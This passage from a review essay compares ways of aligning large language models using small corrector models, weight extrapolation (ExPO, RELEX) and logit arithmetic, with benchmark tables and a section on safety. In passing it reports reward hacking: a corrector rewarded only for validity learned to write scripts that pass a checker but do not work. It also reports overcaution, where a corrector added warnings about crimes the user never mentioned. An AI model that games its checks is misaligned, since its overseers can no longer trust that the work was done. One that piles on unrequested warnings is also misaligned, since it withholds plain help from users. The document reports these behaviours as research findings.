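| Empathy in dialogue | 27.7 | 25.6 | 90.4 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 82.5 |
| Dialogue summaries | 6.2 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 78.7 | 98.8 | 70.1 | 55.2 |
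| BeaverTails, helpful | 18.6 | 9.3 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 25.8 | 9.3 | 30.3 | 47.0 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 21.2 |
| HarmfulQA, helpful | 16.3 | 8.4 | 69.4 | 38.2 | −5.7 | −6.6 | 16.1 |
| HarmfulQA, harmless | 28.0 | 7.0 | 42.1 | 70.7 | 22.1 | 4.1 | 26.4 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

(BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of dangerous or offensive requests. The TruthfulQA row shows the change in reliability.)

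The paper gives two figures for the average gain in helpfulness from this corrector, 68.9% and 21.9%. The first averages the two dialogue scores, 82.5% and 55.2%, and the second averages the helpfulness scores on the two safety sets, 27.6% and 16.1%. The 68.9% figure mostly shows that the corrector writes more sympathetic replies and better dialogue summaries than the older open models. For GPT-4, the same two dialogue scores average 17%.

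The corrector also made some results worse. All three sizes made GPT-4 slightly less reliable on TruthfulQA, by 0.2% to 1.2%. On HarmfulQA, the 7B corrector made Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-70B-Chat less helpful, while the 2B and 13B correctors made both more helpful. Since the middle size did worse than both the smaller and the larger one, these numbers are probably quite noisy.

Length may explain some of the larger gains. Claude 2's answers averaged 26 words or tokens before correction and 90 after, and Claude 2 gained the most helpfulness on both safety sets. GPT-4's answers grew from 80 to 128. But the Llama-2-Chat answers became about a quarter shorter and still scored better on most measures, so length cannot explain all of the gains. GPT-4 also wrote many of the training corrections, so it might favour its own style when judging. Ji and colleagues ran a blind comparison with human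 raters on four targets, and the results were close to those from GPT-4 as judge. On GPT-4's own answers, for example, the net gain in helpfulness was 12.5% when GPT-4 judged and 14.0% when the human raters did.

Some published samples show what the corrector adds when it lengthens an answer. When a user asked for legitimate brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 refused in one sentence. The 13B corrector expanded this into a paragraph that warned against crimes the user had not mentioned and suggested joining a community group. When another user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts, the corrector copied most of Llama-2-70B-Chat's reply and added an incoherent sentence of about 60 words.

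The 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%, just above GPT-4o's 57.5%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gain is probably real but not large.

The target model can also revise its own answer when prompted. GPT-4 gained more helpfulness from revising its own answers than from the 7B corrector (26.6% against 17.5%), but less harmlessness (15.3% against 26.9%). Alpaca2-7B, a weak target, gained more from the corrector on both measures. Raters preferred corrected answers from the older Alpaca-7B to those of a version tuned directly with DPO by a net 49% on helpfulness, but the net preference on harmlessness was close to zero.

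Ji and colleagues also report gains on tasks with right answers. With the 7B corrector, GPT-4 improved by 1.9% on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, by 0.7% on MMLU and by 0.1% on MATH. The reported changes are positive for all eleven targets with both the 2B and the 7B corrector. The corrector seems to copy the original answer when a problem is too hard for it, but perfect copying would give no change, so it must also have fixed some answers. These are net changes, so they don't show how many right answers the corrector made wrong.

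### Deciding how much to change

A corrector that has learned to copy must also detect when it shouldn't. Ji and colleagues recorded a 7B corrector's internal activity as it processed copied answers and corrected ones, and extracted the main direction in which the two sets of activity differed. Adding this direction to the model's activity made it rewrite more, and subtracting it made it copy more. The amount of editing, measured as the number of single changes needed to turn the draft into the final text, rose almost linearly with the amount added ($R^2\approx0.93$).

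They then compared the corrector's internal activity on a question where it rewrote a lot and one where it mostly copied, and found differences mainly in the early layers. They conclude that the early layers determine how much to change and the later layers make the changes. The steering test is good evidence that one internal quantity controls the amount of editing. The evidence for the role of the early layers comes from two examples, and neither result shows that the corrector edits the right drafts.

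### Correcting one sentence at a time

An error early in a draft can make everything after it wrong, and a small corrector that reads only the finished draft has to redo all the work that depends on the error. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore corrects each sentence as it appears. The target model writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the target continues from the corrected version, so it can use its own ability on the steps that follow.

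On 700 problems from MATH, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points, a net gain of about 25 problems. A 70B corrector raised it by 3.6 points after 15 rounds and 4.1 after 20. Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability comes from the target model and the corrector only brings it out. In their comparison, a 2B corrector correcting sentence by sentence did about as well as a 70B corrector working on whole answers, and the method also beat logit arithmetic at every guide size. The corrector's size mattered more, however, when the target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an 8B corrector adding 11.3 points and a 2B one 6.1.

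The results for conversation are less steady. A 2B corrector worked on Llama-2-70B-Chat, and the researchers scored the answer after each round:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (net %) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
| Harmlessness (net %) | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

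The paper's headline gains, 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, come from round 7, the best round for harmlessness. In six of the seven rounds before it, the corrected answers were more harmful than the target's own. A user would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, and a poor choice could make the target's answers less safe. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings between rounds to an unstable evaluation, and the later fall in helpfulness to answers that grow too wordy. They also acknowledge that small correctors have trouble with very difficult inputs unlike their training data.

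### When correction does more harm than good

For tasks with right answers, simple arithmetic shows how careful a corrector must be. Suppose a draft is right with probability $p$. The corrector fixes a wrong draft with probability $f$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$. The final answer is then right with probability $p(1-b)+(1-p)f$, so correction helps only if

$$(1-p)\,f>p\,b$$

Suppose the corrector fixes one wrong draft in five, so $f=0.2$. If the target is right half the time ($p=0.5$), the corrector can break up to 20% of the right drafts before it does net harm. At $p=0.9$ the limit is about 2.2%, and at $p=0.99$ it is 0.2%, or one right draft in 500. A corrector that improves a weak target's accuracy can therefore lower a strong target's accuracy, even if it fixes and breaks drafts at the same rates for both.

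Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition. If a target is right 95% of the time, a corrector that breaks more than one in 19 of the target's right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. Reitich also applies the condition to an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 GSM8K problems. The number right fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers had been wrong at first, so GPT-4 must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones.

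The two rates are known, or can be worked out, for several systems. Welleck and colleagues report accuracy both when the corrector rewrites every draft and when it rewrites only the wrong ones, and the difference gives the share of right drafts that it breaks. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) counts the fixed and broken drafts directly. The last column gives the draft accuracy, $f/(f+b)$, above which a corrector with the same rates would do net harm.

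| System | Right before | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Right after | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welleck and colleagues, easy arithmetic | 60.0% | 98% | 1.4% | 98.3% | 99% |
| Welleck and colleagues, mixed arithmetic | 49.0% | 57% | 9.6% | 73.5% | 86% |
| Welleck and colleagues, GSM8K | 8.6% | 17% | 35% | 21.3% | 33% |
| Reitich, Llama 3.2 after reading Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 40% | 27% | 67.4% | 59% |
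| Reitich, Mistral after reading Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 80% | 5.8% | 85.2% | 93% |
| Xia, stronger model solves all of GSM8K again | 95.6% | 22% | 3.7% | 93.0% | 86% |

On GSM8K, the corrector of Welleck and colleagues more than doubled the target's accuracy, although it broke a third of the right drafts. That did little damage because very few drafts were right. At the same rates of fixing and breaking drafts, a target that solved half the problems would have lost accuracy. In practice the rates would change, because a stronger target's remaining errors are harder to fix, which lowers $f$, but its right answers may be clearer and easier to copy.

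In Reitich's experiment, a model read another model's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and then solved the problem itself. Mistral's solutions misled Llama 3.2, the better of the two models, on 114 of the 419 problems it could solve alone. They helped it on only 32 problems. In a separate test, he asked a model to revise 357 short Python programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also contained material from another model.

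None of these rows covers a small model correcting a much larger one. In Xia's experiment, the second model was DeepSeek's stronger v4-pro, and it still made 47 right answers wrong while correcting 13 wrong ones. A small corrector would presumably do worse.

### Whether small models can find the errors

A corrector first has to notice that an answer is wrong, which may be harder than solving the problem. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models had to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, and most struggled even when they could see the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned to solve problems, was the least accurate. When asked to rewrite a flawed solution, it often kept the first error and then produced several contradictory values, although it could solve the same problem from scratch.

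Small models are also worse at recovering from errors in text they continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted a mistake in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Success rates fell by an average of 78% for models below 30B parameters and 42% for larger ones.

Xia's tests with weaker repair models suggest the same thing. The drafts came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which got 216 of 1,000 word problems wrong. DeepSeek's model fixed 92 of these, but local 7B and 14B Qwen models fixed only 27 and 23. Both Qwen repair models were larger than the model they were correcting, yet they left almost nine in ten errors unfixed.

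### Replies from those who favour correction

Much of the harm comes from rewriting drafts that were already right, and a separate check can prevent this. Xia's system checks each draft for arithmetic slips, unused quantities and similar warning signs, and rewrites only the suspicious drafts. This alone reduced the number of right answers broken from 47 to 7, while the number of wrong answers fixed stayed at 13. The full version writes three candidate repairs for each suspicious draft and accepts a new answer only if its equations support it. In the main run, it fixed 17 wrong answers and broke no right ones, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.9%, though some reruns broke a few.

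With the check, $b$ becomes the chance that the check flags a right draft multiplied by the chance that the corrector then breaks it. If the check flags 1% of right drafts and the corrector breaks one in ten of these, $b$ is 0.1%. That is low enough for correction to help even a target that is right 99% of the time, provided the system still fixes about one error in ten.

How errors are diagnosed strongly affects how often repair breaks something that was already correct. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of repairing formal descriptions of problems, such as statements in logic. When a language model diagnosed the errors, repair broke 11.8% of the correct descriptions, and it broke more descriptions than it fixed. When ordinary programs diagnosed the errors, repair broke 1.3% of the correct descriptions.

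Code is a good case for correction because programs that check it already exist. Fu and colleagues' 0.5B corrector runs only when a validity checker rejects the draft. It raised the share of valid Ansible scripts from 25.0% to 92.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, a far larger model. When GPT-5.4 mini received the error messages and tried to fix its own scripts, it reached only 36.7%. But code that passes the checker may not work. On SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the corrector left the share of GPT-5.4 mini's queries that passed functional tests unchanged at 67.6%. Adding five examples to the prompt, with no corrector, raised this to 70.6%. A version of the corrector rewarded only for validity learned to write scripts that pass the checker rather than scripts that work. Its scripts were valid 99% of the time but resembled the reference scripts much less.

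Another reply is that a separate reader can see errors that the author overlooks. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models corrected errors in outside text but left the same errors uncorrected in their own output. On GSM8K problems, words that signal a correction, such as "Wait", were almost three times as common in responses to outside errors as in responses to the models' own. This supports using a second model, though not necessarily a small one, because the same model also does better when it reads its own work as if it were someone else's.

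Correcting several drafts and then voting also limits the damage from bad corrections, since one spoiled draft rarely changes the majority. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had a model write eight solutions, critique and revise each one four times, and take the most common answer. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 29.4% with voting alone to 58.0%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 79.0% to 81.6%. The method did worse than picking the best draft with a reward model on a few benchmarks, and it needs many more model calls. The experiment doesn't test small correctors, because the model corrects its own drafts, but voting could also be used with a small corrector.

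A smaller intervention leaves the rewriting to the target. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes, very small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to flag steps that are probably wrong. The model is then told in a prompt that the step looks wrong. It fixed at most 11.8% of the flagged errors, but left nearly all of the correct steps flagged by mistake unchanged. Even this low repair rate would help a strong target, because so few correct steps are changed. Unlike a corrector, the probes need access to the target's internal activity.

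There is less evidence on whether a corrector should be trained on the errors of the model it will correct. Welleck and colleagues found that a corrector trained on a small model's drafts did about as well behind a larger model as one trained for that larger model. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on the errors of five open models, and it also worked on GPT-5.4 mini, which was not one of the five. Format errors are similar across models, so this kind of transfer is to be expected for validity, but reasoning errors may be more specific to each model. In logit arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues gained about one point by retraining the guide on its target model's own answers.

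A corrector has the least protection from its own mistakes on open-ended requests. No program can check a piece of advice, and a majority vote can't pick the best of eight letters of condolence, so the corrector alone has to judge whether a draft needs changing. But such answers are seldom simply right or wrong, and a slightly worse sentence does much less harm than a wrong number. Aligner gained most on these requests, and its small losses on GPT-4 came on TruthfulQA, where an answer can be false.

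## The case for extending the weight change from a weaker checkpoint

Guides and correctors leave the target's weights alone. Weight extrapolation changes them, once, and involves no small model. Zheng and colleagues call their version ExPO. If $\theta_0$ stands for a model's weights after supervised fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ for its weights after preference tuning, the new weights are

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

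The same $\alpha$ applies to every weight. If preference tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then $\alpha=0.5$ raises it to 0.53.

"Weak" here means less aligned, not smaller. The conference version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), no longer has "weak-to-strong" in its title.

A developer picks $\alpha$ by trying a few values and keeping the one that gives the best answers. Each value produces a complete new set of weights, so the chosen model runs at normal speed without a second model alongside it. Zheng and colleagues compared values using an outside reward model, which had played no part in training the models they extrapolated, to score responses to about 1,000 held-out instructions. The method therefore needs no further training, but it needs a scorer that has already been trained.

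### Why going further might help

Let $\Omega(\theta)$ be the quality of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\Delta\theta=\theta_1-\theta_0$. For a small step, calculus gives

$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

where the gradient $\nabla\Omega$ is the direction in which quality rises fastest. Extrapolation helps if the last term is positive, which means that quality was still rising in the direction of travel when training stopped. The argument assumes that the step is small enough for the approximation to hold, and that preference tuning improved the model steadily along the way without reaching the best point.

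Consider a model with a single weight, quality $-(\theta-1)^2$, and training that moves the weight from 0 to 0.6:

| $\alpha$ | New weight | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the average of the two checkpoints) | 0.3 | −0.49 |
| 0 (the tuned model) | 0.6 | −0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| 2/3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.04 |
| 4/3 | 1.4 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.64 |

At $\alpha=1$ the weight has overshot its best value, but the model is still better than the tuned one. Any $\alpha$ above 4/3 makes it worse than no extrapolation. The first row shows the effect of averaging. Researchers often average the weights of related models, and the result usually performs somewhere between the originals. Zheng and colleagues found the same when they averaged models from before and after preference tuning, which led them to try extrapolating instead.

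Training might stop at 0.6 because of the KL penalty in the preference-tuning objective. Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac23\theta^2$ from the quality in the example makes 0.6 the best stopping point. At that point the reward is still rising, but the penalty is rising equally fast. Zheng and colleagues also attribute the early stop to sparse feedback, since the model learns what people prefer only through labels or scores on finished texts.

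But the penalty also protects against errors in the reward model, and extrapolation removes some of that protection. The balance at 0.6 guarantees that the training reward keeps rising, but the answers may not keep getting better.

### Twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve published models whose developers had also released the checkpoint from before preference tuning. They tried values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5.

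| Model | Chosen $\alpha$ | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.1 | 10.2 → 11.1 | 13.2 → 14.0 |
| Starling-7B-alpha | 0.2 | 15.0 → 18.2 | 18.3 → 19.5 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 |
| Snorkel-7B | 0.3 | 24.7 → 28.8 | 24.0 → 26.4 |
| Llama3-8B-iter | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 |
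| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.5 | 20.5 → 28.1 | 18.3 → 22.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 0.5 | 8.5 → 11.5 | 10.2 → 11.7 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 0.5 | 11.2 → 15.6 | 15.5 → 17.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 |

(AlpacaEval 2.0, before and after extrapolation.)

All twelve models improved on both measures. The largest length-controlled gain was 4.5 points, for Tulu-2-DPO-70B. Several of the smaller gains are individually within sampling error, but all twelve are unlikely to have improved by chance. The average gain is 4.4 points before the length correction and 2.1 after it, so about half of the uncorrected gain probably came from longer responses. For seven of the models, the value selected using the reward model was 0.5, the top of the range, so a larger value might have done better.

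The effect on tasks with right answers was mixed. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, moved by less than one point for every model. TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, six models improved and six got worse. The two Zephyr models more than doubled their scores, from 14.0% to 28.3% and from 11.4% to 27.3%, while Llama3-8B-iter fell from 67.3% to 59.6%. Because $\alpha$ is chosen by a score on general instructions, a user who needs both better chat and reliable arithmetic would have to check each model's arithmetic separately.

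### Short training, long extrapolation

Zheng and colleagues tested how much training can be replaced by extrapolation. They started from one 7B model and ran DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback's 61,000 preference pairs. They then chose $\alpha$ for each resulting model from much wider ranges than before.

| Share of the data | Tuned (length-controlled win rate, %) | Chosen $\alpha$ | Extrapolated (length-controlled win rate, %) |
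|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1 | 25 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 8 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 0.3 | 20.2 |

(The starting model scored 8.7%.)

With 20% of the data plus extrapolation, the model scored 21.3%, compared with 17.3% for full training alone. Full training plus extrapolation scored 20.2%, which is too close to 21.3% to show that less data is better. Training on a fifth of the data and searching over $\alpha$ therefore at least matched training on all of it.

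The search used held-out data that the plain models had not seen, which might seem unfair, so Zheng and colleagues also trained the plain models on those 1,000 examples. The 20% model's average score from the outside reward model rose from 4.37 to 4.46 with this extra training, and to 6.08 with extrapolation. Training the 20% model with a larger learning rate or more passes through the data also gained less than extrapolation did.

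The 40% run gained only 2.0 points. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned length as a shortcut, since preferred answers in the data average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. Even a very small $\alpha$ made its answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. It isn't clear why the model trained on all the data, which had seen more of the same examples, was less affected. With one model per data size, some of this variation may be chance.

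Adding a second weight to the earlier example shows how a shortcut can make extrapolation less useful. The second weight, $\phi$, controls length and has an ideal value of 0, so quality is $-(\theta-1)^2-\phi^2$. Suppose training moves $\theta$ to 0.6 as before and also pushes $\phi$ to 0.2. Extrapolation with a single $\alpha$ multiplies both changes by the same factor, so it cannot extend one without the other. At $\alpha=0.5$ the quality rises from −0.20 to −0.10, but at $\alpha=1$ it is back at −0.20. The small unwanted change in $\phi$ has lowered the break-even point from 4/3 to 1.

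### Pairs that don't work

ExPO depends on the two checkpoints being consecutive stages of one model's alignment. Zheng and colleagues tried four other pairings, and none produced a better model.

Extending the weight change from a raw pretrained Mistral model to its instruction-tuned version made performance worse. The suggested explanation is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers and doesn't directly optimise for what people prefer, so the weight change it produces is the wrong one to extend.

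The method collapsed on two instruction-tuned Mistral models built on different pretrained models. It relies on mode connectivity, meaning that models tuned from a common starting point are linked by a path of weights along which performance stays good. Models with different starting points may have no such path, in which case the difference between their weights is nearly meaningless.

The last two pairings were two releases of OpenChat and two releases of Google's Gemma. The two models in each pair probably shared a pretrained base, but neither had started from the other. Extrapolation didn't help, even though the second release may well have been better than the first. In the one-weight example, suppose the first release stopped at 0.6 and the second, trained separately, stopped at 1.3. The second is better, with a quality of −0.09 against −0.16. But the best weight lies between them,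 so extrapolating with $\alpha=0.5$ moves further away from it, to 1.65, and lowers the quality to −0.42.

### Reasoning models

Most work since 2025 has moved from chat to reasoning, where reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever a program confirms that its final answer is right. These runs are long and expensive, so researchers have a strong incentive to stop early and extrapolate. How well this works depends on whether the weights move in a straight line for long enough.

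In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line to each weight's values over the course of RLVR training and computed $R^2$, the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. More than 70% of weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Under supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical $R^2$ was about 0.4.

Their explanation is that the reward is noisy. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, so training penalizes a good step in a solution that fails. Over many answers these errors cancel, and only the most frequent patterns of success push the weights consistently in one direction. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning. The median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when the noise became too strong. The low $R^2$ for ordinary supervised fine-tuning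 may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues saw no gain from pairing a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version.

Long extrapolation can fail even when training moves the weights in a roughly straight line. Wang and colleagues took the first 300 steps of a run on a 1.5B model and projected ahead. Accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a projected step of about 900, which corresponds to $\alpha=2$, and then declined, because any error in the estimated direction grows with distance. They therefore alternated projection with real training, which corrects the direction. With 20 real steps followed by 100 projected ones, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. This 6.1-fold reduction was the best case. To reach 40%, a schedule of 100 real and 100 projected steps needed 900 real steps, a 1.6-fold reduction.

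Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use ExPO as a baseline in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. They trained three Qwen models on competition maths for 500 steps and tried to predict the result from the first 15% to 20% of the run. Their method, RELEX, replaces ExPO's single $\alpha$ with a separate forecast for each weight matrix. It collects the matrix's changes at every saved step, finds the one direction that accounts for most of them, fits a line to the progress along that direction, and extends the line to the last step.

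| Model (average of six maths benchmarks, %) | Before training | Full training | ExPO | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8 | 47.1 | 41.7 | 46.2 |

ExPO recovered 87%, 84% and 67% of the gain from full training, and RELEX recovered between 94% and 117%. The comparison leaves out the partly trained checkpoint's score before extrapolation, so it doesn't show how much of ExPO's score came from the first 15% to 20% of training.

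Zheng and colleagues left separate coefficients for different parts of a model to future work, and these results support using them. Part of RELEX's advantage comes from discarding noise. On the 1.5B model, fitting lines to the raw weights instead of the single main direction lowered the score on MATH from 71.6% to 70.7%. ExPO scored 67.7%, so most of RELEX's lead over it probably comes from how far each matrix moves. Fitting a polynomial to the same early steps instead of a line predicted a model that got almost nothing right.

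ExPO needs only two checkpoints, so an outsider can sometimes apply it. RELEX needs many checkpoints from inside a training run, which developers almost never publish. The newer methods mainly help developers cut their own training costs.

### Extrapolating predictions instead of weights

The same idea works on logits, without changing any weights:

$$z=z_1+\alpha\,(z_1-z_0)$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the logits of the tuned and untuned checkpoints. This is logit arithmetic in which the tuned checkpoint is both the tuned guide and the target, and it approximates preference tuning with the penalty $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$. Extrapolating weights should have a similar effect if logits change in proportion to weights. Wang and colleagues found that this roughly holds in reinforcement learning because the nonlinear terms are very small.

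*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports results for this version with $\alpha=1$. Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 25.2% after DPO to 36.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20.2% to 28.6%. These gains are larger than any in the ExPO tests, although those tests used different models. The method did worse than plain DPO on smaller models. The paper lists identical AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, so at least one is probably a copying error. But both models also scored lower than with plain DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a first answer and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

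Running two checkpoints at every token doubles the computation, so Zhu and colleagues also built a version that needs less. It adds one small trainable layer to the model and combines the predictions made with and without that layer. On Qwen2.5-7B, increasing $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 raised the first-answer score on MT-Bench from 8.21 to 8.51 but lowered the follow-up score from 6.70 to 5.58, a decline that a test with single questions would not have shown. None of the other three models declined this much.

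They also used extrapolated predictions as a teacher for a 1.5B reasoning model. Reinforcement learning had already shortened this model's answers to AIME 2024 problems from about 12,600 tokens to 8,500 and raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 37.5%. With $\alpha=0.5$ the answers shrank to 8,100 tokens and accuracy rose to 41.3%. With $\alpha=9$ they shrank to 6,000 tokens and accuracy fell to 29.6%. Extrapolation made answers longer in the DPO experiments and shorter here, in both cases continuing the change in length that training had begun, whether or not that was still useful.

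Other evidence on extrapolating logits is mixed. *Linear Dynamics* reports that it raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 41.9% to 44.6% late in a run. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports small gains on the same test for two 32B models and one 14B model when extrapolating only at selected tokens. Wei and colleagues, starting from early checkpoints, found that extrapolating logits did worse than ExPO on all three models they tested.

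### Effects on safety

Preference tuning also teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data is harmless. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether extrapolating the weight change from safety training before this fine-tuning would make the refusals last. They tuned Llama-2-7B on 65,600 preference comparisons, extended the weight change, fine-tuned the result on other data, and counted how many harmful requests it answered.

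Perin and colleagues extrapolated only the strongest directions in each weight matrix's change, six of them for this model, with $\alpha=1.25$. After fine-tuning on a malicious dataset, the model answered 9% of harmful requests, compared with 63% without extrapolation. After fine-tuning on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, it answered 7%, compared with 52%. Extrapolation lowered maths accuracy after fine-tuning on GSM8K by only 0.6 points. Their explanation is that the model starts close to the edge of a safe region, and extrapolation moves it further inside, so the same fine-tuning no longer moves it out.

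The benefit depended on the quality of the original training. When the model was trained on 22,500 comparisons instead of 65,600, extrapolation made it more vulnerable to one of the three attacks tested, and harmful answers rose from 69% to 81%. Extending the whole weight change, as ExPO does, produced meaningless text at smaller values of $\alpha$ than extending only the strongest directions. Perin and colleagues suspect that the weaker directions contain noise. Wei and colleagues reached the same view from maths training, which makes it more likely that extending the whole change amplifies a good deal of noise along with the signal.

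*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses ExPO's formula to repair safety damage caused by a customer's fine-tuning. It extrapolates the safety training of Llama-3-8B to build an exaggeratedly safe reference model, which is not deployed, then copies safety-related weights from the reference into the damaged layers of the customer's model. Across fine-tuning sets with 1% to 30% harmful examples, repair reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 61.1% to 22.8% without hurting accuracy on the customer's task. The comparison doesn't isolate what extrapolation contributed, since the repair also depends on choosing the right weights to copy. Repair worked much better when the original safety training used preference tuning rather than supervised fine-tuning alone. With DPO, it cut unsafe answers from 56.6% to 20.4%, but with supervised fine-tuning alone it cut them only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

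## The case that small models supply form and large models supply knowledge

Many researchers who build these methods give the same explanation for why a 7B guide can help a 70B target. A model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and instruction and preference tuning mostly change how it answers. A small model can learn a manner of answering about as well as a large one, so it can supply the manner while the large model supplies the content.

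Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis, a name from a 2023 paper on LIMA, a model tuned on a small set of carefully chosen examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates it as the claim that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and capabilities, and alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. The original wording doesn't specify how to tell a format from a capability, and much of the dispute is about that distinction.

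### Scaling pretraining and tuning separately

Emulated fine-tuning allows a direct test, because it can combine an untuned model of one size with the tuning of another. Mitchell and colleagues compared four combinations:

| | Tuning change from the small model | Tuning change from the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small pretrained model | Small tuned model | Down-scaled model |
| Large pretrained model | Up-scaled model | Large tuned model |

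Up-scaling is ordinary steering by a small pair of models. Down-scaling has no practical use, since anyone who can do it already has the large tuned model, but it shows what tuning at a larger scale adds.

The researchers ran the comparison on Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon, using small models with 7B weights and large pretrained models with 65B, 70B and 180B respectively. The prompts were 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 checked each answer for factual errors and estimated the probability that a critical user would be satisfied with it. The researchers rescaled each measure so that the small tuned model scored 0 and the large tuned model scored 1.

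Up-scaling captured nearly 70% of the gain in factuality, averaged over the three families and both sets of prompts. Down-scaling mainly raised helpfulness. Pretraining a larger model therefore seems to add more correct facts, while tuning a larger model seems to make answers more satisfying to users.

The factuality scores depend on GPT-4 as a fact-checker. On 100 answers, about half of which contained an error by GPT-4's count, GPT-4 and human raters agreed 61% of the time on whether there was any error, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Mitchell and colleagues then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them, which makes it a better checker than the human raters, though still a noisy one. The two large Llama-1 models also weren't the same size, because the largest tuned model available had only 33B weights.

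The helpfulness result doesn't fit the hypothesis well. If tuning taught only a style that a small model learns as well as a large one, the 7B model's tuning would account for nearly all of the gain in helpfulness, and tuning the 70B model would add little.

### Which tokens tuning changes

Another way to test the hypothesis is to look at individual tokens. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced the usual method. A tuned model generates an answer, and at each position the untuned model ranks every possible next token given the text so far. A position counts as shifted if the tuned model's token ranks below third. In Llama-2 models, only a small share of positions shifted, and most of those held stylistic words.

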